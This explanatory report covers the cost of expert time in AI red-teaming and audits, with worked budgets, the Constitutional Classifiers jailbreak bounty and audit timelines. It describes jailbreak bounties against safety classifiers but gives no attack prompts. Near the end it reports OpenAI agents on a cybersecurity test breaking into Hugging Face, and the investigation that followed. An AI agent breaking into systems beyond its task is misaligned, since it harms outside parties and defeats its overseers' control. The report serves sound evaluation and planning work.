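# Expert time in AI red-teaming and auditing: measuring its cost and budgeting it across evaluation stages

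## Where expert time goes in a red-team exercise or audit

AI red-teaming means trying to make an AI system behave harmfully or break its safeguards, to learn how it fails. Outside testers of OpenAI's DALL-E image generator, for example, found a type of wording that got past its block on sexually explicit pictures, and the company strengthened the block before release. The name comes from war games, in which a "red team" played the enemy, and AI developers adopted it from computer security.

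An audit is a structured check, often by outsiders, of whether a system or its developer meets stated safety claims or requirements. An auditor might never attack the model. In one case described in OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing*, outside assessors reviewed the company's methods and evidence and pointed out gaps relevant to its decision. OpenAI then addressed those gaps.

Red-team exercises and audits both depend on experts, whose time is scarce. An expert hour is one hour of work by someone whose domain, security or auditing skills the task requires. Elapsed time is the calendar time from the start of an exercise to its end, regardless of how many people take part. Four chemists working together for two eight-hour days put in 64 expert hours over two days of elapsed time.

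Expert hours should produce findings. A finding is a distinct weakness that someone has reproduced and confirmed. Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems*, give the example of GPT-4o's speech feature, which sometimes answered in an imitation of the user's voice. This counts as one finding, however many recordings show it.

Coverage is the share of the relevant weaknesses, risk areas or behaviours that an exercise has examined or found, and a coverage figure means little unless readers know which of these it counts. A team that tests six of eight risk areas has covered 75% of the areas but may have found only a small part of the weaknesses in each. A large number of prompts does not guarantee high coverage either. Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 practitioners who build or reuse red-teaming datasets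 for *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*. One practitioner complained that a well-known set with more than 100 harmful actions mostly reworded the same ones.

An automated grader is a model or classifier that labels outputs or transcripts in place of a person. For DALL-E 3, OpenAI used a GPT-4 classifier to check that the system refused or adequately rewrote requests that violated its policy.

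### The steps of the work

An exercise has seven steps: scoping, building the tests, probing the system, grading its outputs, confirming findings, reporting, and retesting after fixes. In a small exercise, one person may do most of these in an afternoon. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 228 published exercises and methods, 38 of them manual. Some had a single prompting role, others had separate people for prompting, judging and reporting, and engagements lasted from thirty minutes to two weeks.

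Scoping is the stage that decides what to test. It centres on a threat model, which describes who might cause harm with the system, by what means, and to whom. CSET's *AI Red Teaming Design* names the threat model and the choice of software tools as the two key factors in planning an exercise. At OpenAI, internal staff set the first priorities because they have seen the early test results, and outside experts then narrow or widen the list. The company's top priorities included natural sciences, power-seeking behaviour and cybersecurity for GPT-4, and misleading images and bias for DALL-E 3. So scoping needs an experienced red-teamer or auditor to lead it, an engineer who knows the system, and a few hours from an expert in each relevant field.

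The few hours spent writing instructions matter a good deal. Feffer and colleagues ran 22,500 simulated attacks on five models, changing only the instructions to the attacker. More attacks succeeded when the instructions named the risk very broadly or very precisely than when they fell in between, and fewer succeeded when the instructions explicitly defined harm. The attacker was a language model, so the effects may differ in size for human testers, but the results suggest that whoever writes the instructions limits which harms testers are likely to find.

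The next step is to create the tests and the rules for grading them. Engineers provide access to the model and build the interface, which should save expert time if it is well made, for instance by showing several of the model's answers side by side. The grading rules need a domain expert because the hard cases depend on the content of the answers. For example, if a model responds to a request for bomb-making instructions with purely fictional ones, someone must decide whether that is a failure because the model went along with the request, or harmless because nobody could use the answer. Practitioners told Alvarado Garcia and colleagues that they struggled with cases like this. One of them discarded 100 copyright prompts from HarmBench, an established test set, because the labels did not fit his understanding of copyright violation. If an expert settles such questions early, graders don't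 have to settle them repeatedly and inconsistently.

Probing means typing a request, reading the answer, changing approach and trying again. Who should do it depends on the risk. Experienced red-teamers know how to get around safeguards, while scientists, doctors and lawyers can recognize a dangerous answer in their own field. Crowdworkers and members of the public need no skill in attacking systems, and *Reality Check* (2025) recommends public participants as a complement to experts, who may not anticipate how a system fails in another language or culture.

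Expertise can also come from lived experience. For *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026) recruited 20 people who had faced prejudice in South Korea for attending universities outside Seoul, and who drew on that experience to work out how to elicit biased answers. A budget that counts only people with doctorates as experts would leave them out.

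In what OpenAI calls subject-matter expert probing, specialists try out a model and report through surveys on what it can do, without trying to stress-test particular safeguards. This is not red-teaming in the strict sense, but it takes time from the same biologists and chemists that red-teaming relies on.

Someone then has to grade the outputs. One practitioner in the interviews had run a competition that produced more than 2 million chats. At one minute per chat, reading them would take over 33,000 hours. Automated graders exist largely because people can't read that much. A crowdworker can label a plainly abusive output, but it takes a chemist to judge whether a recipe for a poison gas would work. Only eight of the 22 people Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed reported any human evaluation in their pipeline, and none had worked with experts from outside computer science on red-teaming.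 Most interviewees were doctoral students, so large developers may do better.

Confirming a finding means reproducing it, checking that it isn't a duplicate and judging how serious it is. The same attack may work on one model and fail on another, or work only once. An engineer or an experienced red-teamer can do the reruns, but a domain expert has to judge whether the result would help anyone do harm. This judgement gets harder as models improve, and Ahmad and colleagues expect the knowledge needed to judge outputs correctly to keep rising.

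Reporting takes more time than one might expect. OpenAI asks each red-teamer to record the prompt and output, the category and level of risk, and the reasons for choosing that level. Its staff then decide whether an existing policy covers the example, whether the output violates that policy, or whether they need a new one. Report writers also have to be careful about what they claim, because red-teaming can prove that a weakness exists but not that there are none, as CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, notes in its summary of a workshop on AI testing in December 2024.

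After the developer makes a fix, engineers rerun the recorded attacks, and OpenAI turns many of them into automated tests for later models. Rerunning old prompts shows only whether the fix stops those prompts. An experienced red-teamer has to try new variations to learn whether it also removes the underlying weakness. Planners who treat retesting as purely mechanical will not budget expert hours for this work.

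An audit follows similar steps, but experts spend less time probing and more time reading documents and checking whether the developer's evidence supports its claims.

Job titles are a poor guide to this work. *Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming* (2025) sorts red-teamers by how they are paid, the expertise they need and their relationship to the organiser. A salaried security engineer, a toxicologist on a short contract and a volunteer at a public event differ in all three respects. The organiser can assign work to the engineer and must book the toxicologist in advance, but cannot be sure the volunteer will attend.

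### The stages of a model's life

The word "stage" can mean a step of work, such as scoping, probing or grading, or a point in the model's life, and plans go wrong when people confuse the two. A training checkpoint (a saved copy of an unfinished model), the period before release and the period after release are evaluation stages, and each can include all seven steps.

What experts can learn in an hour of testing depends on the evaluation stage. On an early checkpoint without safeguards, they can learn about the model's underlying capabilities while the developer still has time to respond. But Ahmad and colleagues note that such versions are harder to use, may not show all of the finished model's capabilities, and can yield results that the next version makes obsolete. Closer to release, once safeguards are in place, testers can look for what the safeguards miss. After release, when the public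 is already using the product, they can test all of it, including the monitoring and enforcement that a pre-release copy may lack.

Even a thorough exercise produces results that hold only for one version of a system under particular conditions. CSET advises developers who want to track changes to repeat the exercise regularly, and every repeat draws on the same pool of people.

### Why the hours are scarce

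Few people are qualified to do this work. "Human evaluators are really hard to recruit," one practitioner told Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, even though he was not looking for specialists such as virologists. Testing whether a model can help with biological weapons requires someone who knows the biology well enough to spot a subtle error in a protocol, and people with that knowledge are hard to recruit because they generally have other jobs.

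Access requirements further reduce the number of experts who can do the work. A developer has to trust outsiders with an unreleased product and with knowledge of attacks that could spread if leaked. Only people with a security clearance can do testing that touches on classified weapons information. Outsiders may also have conflicts of interest, since early access to a model can give a researcher or business an advantage over rivals. Independent testers who work without the developer's approval risk losing access altogether. One interviewee's laboratory lost access to OpenAI's API after its red-teaming triggered a warning about the terms of use.

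Release dates compress the work into a short period, because the version closest to the product, with all its safeguards, exists only late in development. If testers start earlier, part of their work may go out of date. Waiting leaves little time before launch, and a specialist who can spare five hours a week cannot supply forty in the final week. Hiring more people at that point helps only if they already have access and know the system.

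The work also wears people down. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2025) compares red-teamers with content moderators, who review disturbing posts for online platforms. Red-teamers also have to play the part of someone who wants such material, and they help to produce it. In earlier research that the paper draws on, red-teamers reported poor sleep, intrusive thoughts, hypervigilance and moral injury, the guilt or shame that follows from acting against one's own values. Some felt worse about themselves as they got better at the job. Many work on contracts without health benefits, and confidentiality agreements make it risky to speak about the job's effects on them.

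It is not clear how common this is. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) found little empirical research on the psychological effects. Pendse and colleagues base much of their case on comparisons with actors, therapists, war photographers and moderators, and they acknowledge that red-teamers in an Anthropic study felt positively about their tasks. Kim and colleagues provide more direct evidence, though from only 20 people in single sessions of 120 to 150 minutes. Their participants reported stress and negative thoughts about their own group, but also a stronger sense of agency. The researchers had turned away seven applicants who showed symptoms of trauma. This was surely right, but it also means that organisers may need to avoid asking the people with the most relevant experience.

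Forty paid hours include fewer than forty hours of probing. Pendse and colleagues recommend limiting exposure, giving people varied assignments, and setting aside time for debriefing, in which testers talk through with colleagues how the work felt, and the budget needs to cover all of this. How much exposure is too much remains a matter of judgement. *I've Seen Enough* (2025), a study of content moderators that points to similar risks for red-teamers, lists the effect of workload and exposure limits among the questions for future research. Automation may not solve the problem. If software takes over the routine attacks, the people who remain may get the strangest and most disturbing cases, and so work fewer hours but find each one harder to bear.

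*The Human Factor in AI Red Teaming* (2024), a workshop proposal, asked how organisations could protect red-teamers from harm. Two years later, Qian, Chandhiramowuli and colleagues convened a workshop at CHI, the main conference on human-computer interaction, on the tension between expanding red-teaming and looking after the people who do it. *Human Expertise for AI Red-Teaming and Scalable Evaluation* (2026) presents this tension as an unsolved problem.

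### The planning problem

Suppose a developer has 400 expert hours to test a new model for three risks: help with biological weapons, help with cyberattacks, and bad advice to people in a mental health crisis. It plans to test a training checkpoint, the near-final model, and the released product, which makes nine combinations of risk and evaluation stage. An even split gives each combination about 44 hours, which must cover everything from scoping to retesting.

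There is no particular reason to think an even split is best. A virologist cannot fill in for a security specialist, and hours left over from the checkpoint cannot be used in launch week if the experts have gone back to their jobs. In practice, the 400 hours are therefore several smaller budgets, one for each kind of expert in each period. The developer also cannot simply copy what others have spent, because published costs are sparse and cover different things.

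The developer needs expert time to help it decide whether to release the model, whether to add safeguards first, and whether to restrict who can use it. Each decision has a threshold, which is the probability or measured level at which the preferred action changes. If the developer would restrict the biology features whatever the testers found, another 44 hours on biology cannot improve that decision, though they might still help engineers design the restriction. The same number of hours from a security specialist could change what the developer does if the cybersecurity results are close to the threshold for release.

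## Recording hours and turning them into a cost

Knowing how long earlier exercises took helps in judging whether 400 expert hours is a lot. But organisers count hours differently, and one method can give several times the total of another for the same work.

### Ways of counting hours

The most direct method is a timesheet, on which testers write down their hours as they work, ideally split by step. Timesheets can include work that leaves no trace on a computer, such as reading a toxicology textbook or arguing with a colleague over whether an answer is dangerous. However, people often fill them in from memory at the end of the week and round to the nearest half day, and those who charge by the hour have a reason to round up.

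Some organisers ask testers for a single estimate of their hours when they submit a finding. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) did this in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, where everyone who submitted an attack to a bug bounty (a scheme that pays outsiders for the weaknesses they find) also estimated how long it had taken to develop. Such estimates leave out the time of testers who submitted nothing. If one tester succeeds after 30 hours and nine others each give up after 30, the average calculated from submissions is 30 hours per finding, although the testers spent 300 hours in total.

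A survey can reach the people who found nothing, but it relies on memory, and the people who answer may not be typical.

Access logs record the time of every request to the model, so testers don't have to remember their hours. But the logs don't show how long a tester worked on each request, so that has to be estimated. One way is to divide the day into equal periods, called buckets, and assume that a tester worked throughout any bucket in which they sent a request. Suppose a tester sends requests at 10:02, 10:04, 10:31 and 11:10. With five-minute buckets, the requests fall into three buckets, for a total of 15 minutes. Half-hour buckets give 90 minutes, and one-hour buckets give two hours. The 15-minute total is far too low if the tester spent the gaps working out what to try next, while two hours is far too high if they were taking a break.

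Some errors remain whatever the bucket length. A few of the testers recruited for *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) used other language models to help develop their attacks, and the organiser's logs cannot record time spent in someone else's product. Two people who share an account count as one. A script that runs overnight adds eight hours when its owner wasn't working.

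### The 2025 Constitutional Classifiers bounty

Sharma's team, most of them at the AI developer Anthropic, combined logs with a survey and published enough detail for readers to follow the calculation. They had built filters that screen users' requests to Anthropic's Claude model and its answers. They wanted to know whether outsiders could find a universal jailbreak, a single method of bypassing safeguards that works on most of a set of harmful requests. The set had ten questions related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and a successful tester could earn up to $15,000.

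The team received 800 applications and invited 405 people. It estimates that 183 of them were active, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and had at least three blocked. Its mean estimate of the total effort is 4,720 hours, which is about 26 hours per active tester or 12 per person invited. A planner who reuses an "hours per tester" figure needs to know whether it is averaged over active testers or everyone invited.

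To get the estimate, the team surveyed active testers partway through the programme. It paid $50 per response and told people that the payment did not depend on the hours they reported. It used the answers of 69 respondents. The calculation, which the paper sets out in Appendix H.4, then has five steps:

1. **Fit the bucket length.** For the 69 respondents, the team had both reported hours and logs up to the day they answered. It looked for the bucket length at which the logs gave a total as close as possible to the total that the respondents reported.
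2. **Apply it to everyone.** Each tester's time is the bucket length multiplied by the number of buckets in which that tester sent at least one query. Adding up all testers gives the total for the programme.
3. **Resample the respondents.** A different set of respondents would have produced a different bucket length. To see how much this matters, the team drew a new group at random from the 69, returning each name to the pool after drawing it, so that some people appeared several times and others not at all. It fitted a new bucket length to that group and recalculated the total. Statisticians call this procedure a bootstrap, and the team repeated it 100,000 times to get a spread of totals.
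4. **Test the spread on people whose answers are known.** The team split the respondents into groups of 45 and 24, ran the bootstrap on the 45, and used it to predict the total hours of the 24. It did this for 1,000 different splits. An interval that deserves to be called a 90% interval should contain the reported total in about 90% of them.
5. **Widen the interval until it passes.** A 90% interval normally runs from the 5th percentile of the bootstrap results to the 95th. Here the team had to stretch it from roughly the 0.05th percentile to the 99.95th. Applied to the whole programme, those limits gave 3,242 to 7,417 hours.

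The last step matters most for anyone who wants to copy the method, because resampling alone would have produced a far too narrow interval. This is probably because people work differently. One tester may think for twenty minutes between queries while another sends a query every minute, so no single bucket length fits both.

Even the wide interval leaves out error in the reported hours, which the team treated as accurate both when it fitted the bucket length and when it tested the result. If the respondents claimed a fifth more hours than they had worked, the real total would be about 3,900, and the test in step 4 would not reveal the problem because the 24 would have exaggerated too. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that relying on self-reports may have led to an overestimate. Scripted queries seem to have mattered less. When the team left out queries that came much faster than anyone could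 type them, the mean moved by less than 150 hours.

The abstract and Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the web page that announced the work, both give the effort as "over 3,000 estimated hours", and the web page adds that the testing lasted two months. This is cautious, because 3,000 is just below the bottom of the interval, but if the self-reports were a fifth too high, the bottom would fall to about 2,700. The mean and the interval are better for planning, because an organiser who prepares for 3,000 hours of testing and gets 7,000 will run short of people to answer questions and check reports.

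These hours also did not all come from experts. The people invited included motivated newcomers as well as university professors and experienced red-teaming contractors. The total covers time spent trying to break the system, regardless of the person's skill.

The total hours recorded depend heavily on whose hours an organiser includes. For a week-long public demonstration in February 2025, Anthropic reported 339 testers and about 3,700 hours. It counted only people who got past at least one of the eight questions, to focus on those with some skill at jailbreaking. All 13,960 people who tried the demonstration spent more than 10,000 hours in total, and those Anthropic left out averaged about half an hour each. Anthropic's method is reasonable for describing capable attackers, but it excludes the hours of skilled people who failed on the first question. The bounty's rule of 15 queries and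 three blocks avoids this flaw because it measures effort.

Cunningham and colleagues estimated 1,736 hours for their follow-up bounty from logs with five-minute buckets. The bounty turned up one high-risk vulnerability in the final system. Testers made about 198,000 attempts, or one every 32 seconds, which is fast for someone who reads the answers. Either testers automated some of the work, or the short buckets left out much of the time they spent thinking. Comparing 1,736 hours with the first group's 4,720 does not show that the second group worked about a third as hard.

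### The cost formula

Hours become a cost when someone multiplies them by a rate and adds what the rate leaves out:

**Total cost = sum of (hours × loaded rate) + recruitment + access + tooling + management**

The sum has a separate entry for each kind of labour at each step of the work. Ten hours of grading by a virologist and ten by an engineer are two entries, at different rates. If an exercise covers several evaluation stages, each stage needs its own entries too.

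A loaded rate is what an hour of someone's work costs the organisation, which is more than their hourly pay. Suppose a security engineer earns $150,000 a year, or $72 an hour over 2,080 paid hours. Benefits, payroll taxes and office costs might add 30%, bringing the total to $195,000. After holidays, training and meetings, the engineer may have only 1,500 hours a year for projects, which makes the loaded rate $130 an hour. Counting staff at $72 an hour and contractors at their full invoices makes staff look much cheaper than they are.

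*Recruitment* covers finding, screening and contracting people. The 2025 bounty received more than four applications for every tester who became active. Anthropic had a language model score the applicants' answers for effort, skill and ethics. Staff review would have taken about 133 hours at ten minutes per application.

*Access* means giving testers secure use of the model, and mistakes can be expensive. Cunningham and colleagues first gave testers credits to spend on Anthropic's models, then switched to a special version of the model that used no credits, partly to stop people misusing the platform. They also had to filter their query counts, because some accounts may have joined for reasons other than red-teaming.

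*Tooling* includes interfaces, automated graders and computing. *Management* includes supervision, legal work, answering testers' questions and handling their reports. The 2025 bounty received 113 reports, and the organisers set 28 aside because they were not applicable, concerned the wrong subject or had been replaced by a resubmission. One report looked like a universal jailbreak until the team traced it to a mistake it had made in deploying the filters. The 4,720 hours cover only the testers' time, so they exclude all of this checking. If a budget already lists managers and engineers by the hour, their time should not be counted again under management or tooling.

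### Pricing Ofcom's exercise

*Red Teaming for GenAI Harms* (2024), from the United Kingdom's online safety regulator, Ofcom, provides useful numbers for the formula. It describes a fictional social media service, used mostly by children, that wants to add a chatbot. Before launch, the service tests whether the chatbot will produce text or images that encourage eating disorders. The team writes some prompts by hand, uses a language model to turn them into 10,000 variations, and has classifiers judge the answers.

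Ofcom estimates that this would take 143 person-days but gives no day rates. The costs below assume loaded rates of $1,200 a day for the AI specialist, $800 for the specialist in eating disorders and child safety, and $600 for each technologist.

| Step | AI specialist (days) | Harm specialist (days) | Technologists (days) | Total person-days | Cost at assumed rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assembling the team | 5 | 5 | 0 | 10 | $10,000 |
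| Scoping | 6 | 6 | 0 | 12 | $12,000 |
| Developing scenarios | 7 | 7 | 7 | 21 | $18,200 |
| Running the exercise | 5 | 0 | 50 | 55 | $36,000 |
| Analysing results | 10 | 10 | 10 | 30 | $26,000 |
| Drafting the report | 5 | 5 | 5 | 15 | $13,000 |
| **Total** | **38** | **33** | **72** | **143** | **$115,200** |

At eight hours a day, 143 person-days is 1,144 hours. If each step starts when the previous one ends, the elapsed time is 38 working days, or nearly eight weeks. Ofcom also gives a total of 98 "days per person", which is the sum of the entries for individual roles. This total measures neither effort nor elapsed time, so it is not useful for planning.

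Running the exercise takes 55 days, or 38% of the total, and 31% of the money. The rest goes on preparing, analysing and writing up, so counting only the running days would understate the size of the exercise.

The total is more sensitive to some of the assumed rates than to others. A flat $800 a day for everyone gives $114,400, which is almost the same. If the technologists cost twice as much, at $1,200 a day, the total rises to $158,400. If the harm specialist is a psychiatrist with a full clinic, who might charge $2,400 a day, the total is $168,000. The harm specialist works only 23% of the days, yet tripling their rate raises the total by 46%. Almost all estimates of this kind are more sensitive to the scarcest person's rate than that person's share of the days suggests, which is one reason to list each kind of labour separately.

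Ofcom leaves out computing costs because it expects most services to use machines they already have, though it accepts that small companies and independent testers may have to pay more. It also leaves out the cost of fixing the problems the team finds. The table has no entry for retesting after the fixes, so a real budget would need to add one.

The schedule may also be hard on the harm specialist. One of Ofcom's interviewees said that red-teamers often reach a saturation point after 20 hours of reviewing content, and ten days of analysis is 80 hours. Classifiers do the first sorting in this example, and not all analysis involves looking at distressing pictures, but a cautious organiser would split the work between two or three specialists and pay to recruit each of them.

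The developer in the previous section has 400 hours, fewer than the 568 that Ofcom's two specialists alone put in for one kind of harm and one round of testing. Splitting the 400 hours evenly would leave about 44 for each combination of risk and evaluation stage, less than half of the 120 person-hours that Ofcom allows for writing the report. The developer will have to do smaller exercises, share preparation between them, or drop some combinations.

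### Fixed and marginal cost

A fixed cost stays the same however much testing follows, while a marginal cost is what one more unit of testing adds. Dividing the total bill by the hours of testing gives an average that includes the fixed costs, so it is a poor guide to whether another day of testing is worth paying for.

In Ofcom's exercise, assembling the team, scoping, developing scenarios and drafting the report would cost about the same if the run were twice as long. At the assumed rates these steps come to $53,200. Running and analysis come to $62,000, and a longer run would make both grow, assuming that analysis keeps pace with the number of results. There are then three ways to price a person-day of running:

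- Labour for the run alone is about $655.
- Adding the analysis that each day creates brings it to about $1,127, which is the marginal cost.
- Dividing the whole bill by 55 days gives about $2,095, which is the average.

A manager who uses the first figure will authorise more testing than the team can analyse. The average makes an extra day look nearly twice as expensive as it is, so a manager who relies on it may turn down a useful one. Doubling the run would raise the total by 54%, from $115,200 to $177,200.

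Repeat exercises should cost less for the same reason. Ofcom's estimate is for a service doing this for the first time, and Ofcom thinks costs may fall as the service gains experience. If the second exercise needed only half as much work to assemble the team, scope and develop scenarios, it would cost about $20,000 less. Assuming a larger saving would be risky, because a new harm needs a new specialist and a changed model may need different scenarios.

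Marginal cost also jumps when an organiser has to bring in someone new. Suppose screening, contracting and setting up secure access cost $1,500 per expert, and the expert charges $100 an hour. The average cost per hour is then $250 if the expert works ten hours, and about $138 if they work forty. This favours using fewer people for longer, until they tire or run out of ideas. At that point, a second expert may be worth the extra money.

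### Published hours and pay

In July 2024 Ofcom found that no firm had disclosed the full cost of running a red-team exercise. Firms had released only partial figures, which the table lists beside more recent ones from Anthropic. The three oldest rows describe weaker models, and their pay figures need checking before they are used as current prices.

| Exercise | People | Hours | Pay | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
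| Anthropic's crowdworkers, 2022 | 324 crowdworkers | No total; eight months elapsed | $15 to $20 an hour | Ofcom |
| GPT-4 before release, 2022–23 | 50 domain experts | 10 to 40 each, so 500 to 2,000 in all | About $100 an hour | Ofcom |
| Llama 2, 2023 | 350, about 20 of them employees | None given | None given | Ofcom |
| Constitutional Classifiers bounty, published 2025 | 183 active of 405 invited | 4,720 (90% interval 3,242 to 7,417) | $95,000 in total | Sharma and colleagues |
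| Public demonstration, February 2025 | 339 who passed at least one question; 13,960 in all | About 3,700; over 10,000 in all | $55,000 in prizes | Anthropic |
| Follow-up bounty, final system, published 2026 | None given | 1,736 | Up to $35,000 per reward | Cunningham and colleagues |

For GPT-4, multiplying the figures gives between $50,000 and $200,000 in experts' pay. The range is wide because Ofcom's account gives the range of hours individuals spent, but not how many spent close to 10 hours and how many close to 40. The estimate excludes the time OpenAI staff spent recruiting the experts, giving them access and reading what they sent back over six months.

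The table gives an hourly rate and the number of people for the crowdworkers, and Ofcom adds that they produced nearly 40,000 prompts, but nobody can calculate the cost without knowing how long a prompt took. At five minutes each, the work would come to about 3,300 hours and $50,000 to $67,000. At fifteen minutes, it would be 10,000 hours and $150,000 to $200,000. For Llama 2, Meta's 2023 model, the table gives the number of people but not the time they spent. For Google's red team, Ofcom learned that exercises typically lasted between one and a half and three months, but not how many people worked on them.

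Bounty payments can also give a misleading hourly cost. Dividing $95,000 by 4,720 hours gives about $20 an hour, with a range of $13 to $29 across the interval. This is close to what Anthropic had paid crowdworkers three years earlier, and about a fifth of the $100 an hour reported for GPT-4's experts. At the experts' rate, the same testing would have cost $472,000.

We can't conclude from the $20 average that a bounty buys expert time at an 80% discount, because the organiser paid testers by results and those who found nothing may have earned nothing beyond $50 for a survey. Testers accept uncertain pay for the prize, the reputation or the fun, but a virologist with a full-time job may not. The payout also excludes the cost of Anthropic's own staff and any fee to HackerOne, which ran the bounty. Because testers choose how long to work, the organiser can't direct them to a neglected risk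 as it could direct 4,720 hours of paid time.

Payouts are also hard to predict. During the February demonstration, Anthropic announced prizes of $10,000 and $20,000. Four participants got through all eight questions in the last two days, and the company also rewarded the two who had not qualified for either prize, so it paid $55,000 instead of $30,000. For the 2026 programme, Cunningham's team raised the top reward, paid extra for more detailed answers and cut rewards for attacks that worked on fewer questions. A bounty budget should therefore include both an expected payout and a maximum liability, which is the most the bounty could pay out if testers do well.

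### The cost of timing people

Some evaluations also pay experts to do the same tasks as the AI. This human baseline records how well the experts do, or how long they take, so that an evaluator can compare a model with them. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, times people on tasks for this purpose. These experts come from the same small group of security specialists, engineers and scientists as red-teamers, although they are not looking for weaknesses.

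The cost depends on the number of tasks, the attempts at each, the length of an attempt and the hourly rate. Fifty tasks that average four hours, with three people attempting each, take 600 hours and cost $60,000 at $100 an hour. If the evaluator needs three successful attempts per task and only 60% succeed, each task will need five attempts on average. The total then rises to 1,000 hours and $100,000, assuming failures take as long as successes. One task that takes a 40-hour working week would use 200 hours over five attempts, half of the example developer's budget.

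Accurate recording matters even more here than in red-teaming, because the hours are part of the result. If the recorded time includes a lunch break, people will seem slower than they are, and a model that can do the task will seem more capable by comparison. Pay can also distort the times, because an hourly wage gives people no reason to hurry and a bonus for speed may lead them to submit careless work. Evaluators should record active time and breaks separately, and state whether the reported times include failed attempts.

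Evaluators can reuse a baseline for later models as long as the task stays the same and its solution hasn't leaked, whereas red-team results go out of date sooner. A baseline's cost is mostly fixed, so a $100,000 baseline used for ten models costs $10,000 per model.

### The minimum to report

Few reports on red-teaming exercises include enough detail to calculate their cost. Feffer and colleagues' review classifies only nine of 38 manual exercises by duration and 19 by number of participants. Those lists are incomplete (they leave out the 2025 bounty, for which both figures were published), so the true numbers are somewhat higher. Still, a planner looking for a comparable exercise will usually find little more than the number of testers and prompts.

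A report that lets readers compare costs needs at least the following:

- **People.** How many the organiser invited and how many were active, by kind of expertise, with the rule for calling someone active.
- **Hours.** The total for each kind of labour and each step, including staff who planned, graded and managed. The report should say whether the hours come from timesheets, self-reports, surveys or logs. If they come from logs, it should give the bucket length, and any estimate needs a range.
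- **Elapsed time.** The start and end dates, separate from the hours.
- **Pay.** Whether testers earned money by the hour or by results, how much the organiser paid in total, and whether the rates are loaded.
- **Other costs.** Recruitment, access, tooling and management, with a list of whatever the total leaves out.
- **What the testers worked on.** The version of the model, its safeguards, the evaluation stage and the instructions. Feffer and colleagues argue that nobody can interpret red-teaming results without the instructions, and the same goes for a cost per finding.
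- **What came out.** The number of attempts and of confirmed findings, and the rule for counting a finding.

An organiser already has most of this information in its contracts, calendars and logs. The likely exception is the hours of salaried staff, which it could record with a simple timesheet from the first day of scoping. Companies that don't want to publish what they pay can still publish the hours for each kind of labour and let readers apply their own rates, as they can with Ofcom's 143 days.

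## What an audit takes

The time red-teamers need depends mainly on how many things they try. The time an audit takes depends much more on other people: the lawyers who agree on the terms of access, the engineers who explain the system, and the managers who decide what can be published. An audit budget modeled on a red-team exercise will leave out most of the time spent working with these people.

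### Auditing a model or auditing its developer

Auditing a model means finding out how it behaves, so the auditor needs suitable versions of it and enough computing power to test them. For its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) received the final version, a version without guardrails, the model's unedited written reasoning, and a guide to setting up the software through which the model acts. OpenAI also updated its answers to a METR questionnaire about risk. Experts spend most of their time in such an audit running tests and interpreting the results, so the work looks fairly similar to red-teaming.

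An auditor of an AI developer checks whether the company's evidence supports its claims about risk, and whether the company does what it has promised. The auditor works mostly with documents and people. In a February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that its model Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of automating research and development. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that this argument relied mainly on an internal survey of 16 Anthropic employees. Anthropic had used a survey because the model already scored near the top of most of the company's automated tests. METR (2026) judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, and objected to the survey's sample size, framing and coarse questions.

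Discovering this took someone who knows how to judge a survey and who had permission to see how Anthropic used it. An auditor could have prompted the model for a month without finding any of it. Security specialists alone can't adequately audit a developer's safety process.

From 16 February to 16 March 2026, METR assessed the risks from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models. The companies also let METR review unpublished evidence, according to Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*. METR surveyed 349 technical staff and managers about how they use AI at work. It wrote a private report for each company before producing the public one, which appeared on 19 May, two months after the assessment ended.

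### Where the time goes

The best public record of how auditors spend their time comes from an investigation rather than a routine audit. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI invited two METR staff members and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, to examine how the agents had behaved. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives the dates:

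| 2026 | Work |
|---|---|
| 29 July | The two sides agree on seven questions |
| 30–31 July | First visit, the only one in the original plan |
| 5–6 August | Second visit, to find out how OpenAI had selected the data and to run more experiments |
| 12–14 August | OpenAI returns comments and redactions; the investigators ask for more complete data |
| 15–16 August | Third visit, with about 1,200 transcripts of agents' work |
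| 19–24 August | The investigators submit a new draft and OpenAI reviews it twice |
| 26 August | Publication |

Three people spent six days on site, which is 18 person-days, or 144 hours at eight hours a day. They also wrote and revised the report off site. If all three worked every weekday from the agreement to publication, plus the weekend of the third visit, the total would be 69 person-days. The true total probably lies between these two estimates.

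METR and OpenAI first negotiated the scope of the investigation, which limited what the investigators could achieve in the hours they spent. Six of the seven questions resembled ones METR had already proposed for investigations of this kind, and OpenAI asked for the seventh. The agreement excluded whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, how the behaviour had arisen in training, and whether OpenAI's planned remedies would work. A narrow scope saves time, but an outsider deciding whether to trust the company would most want answers to the excluded questions.

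The investigators then had to learn how the system worked. They spoke at some length with nine OpenAI researchers, partly to understand how the company had put the data together. These conversations also took up expert hours at the developer, while the same people were busy with the company's own investigation.

The three investigators could not read all of the roughly 1,300 transcripts themselves, as many were millions of tokens long (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word). They gave most of the reading to AI agents, which produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. At two minutes a page, a thousand pages would take one person 33 hours, nearly a quarter of the 144 hours on site. The investigators ran twelve automated searches of the transcripts but did not have time to read and use much of the analysis from several of them.

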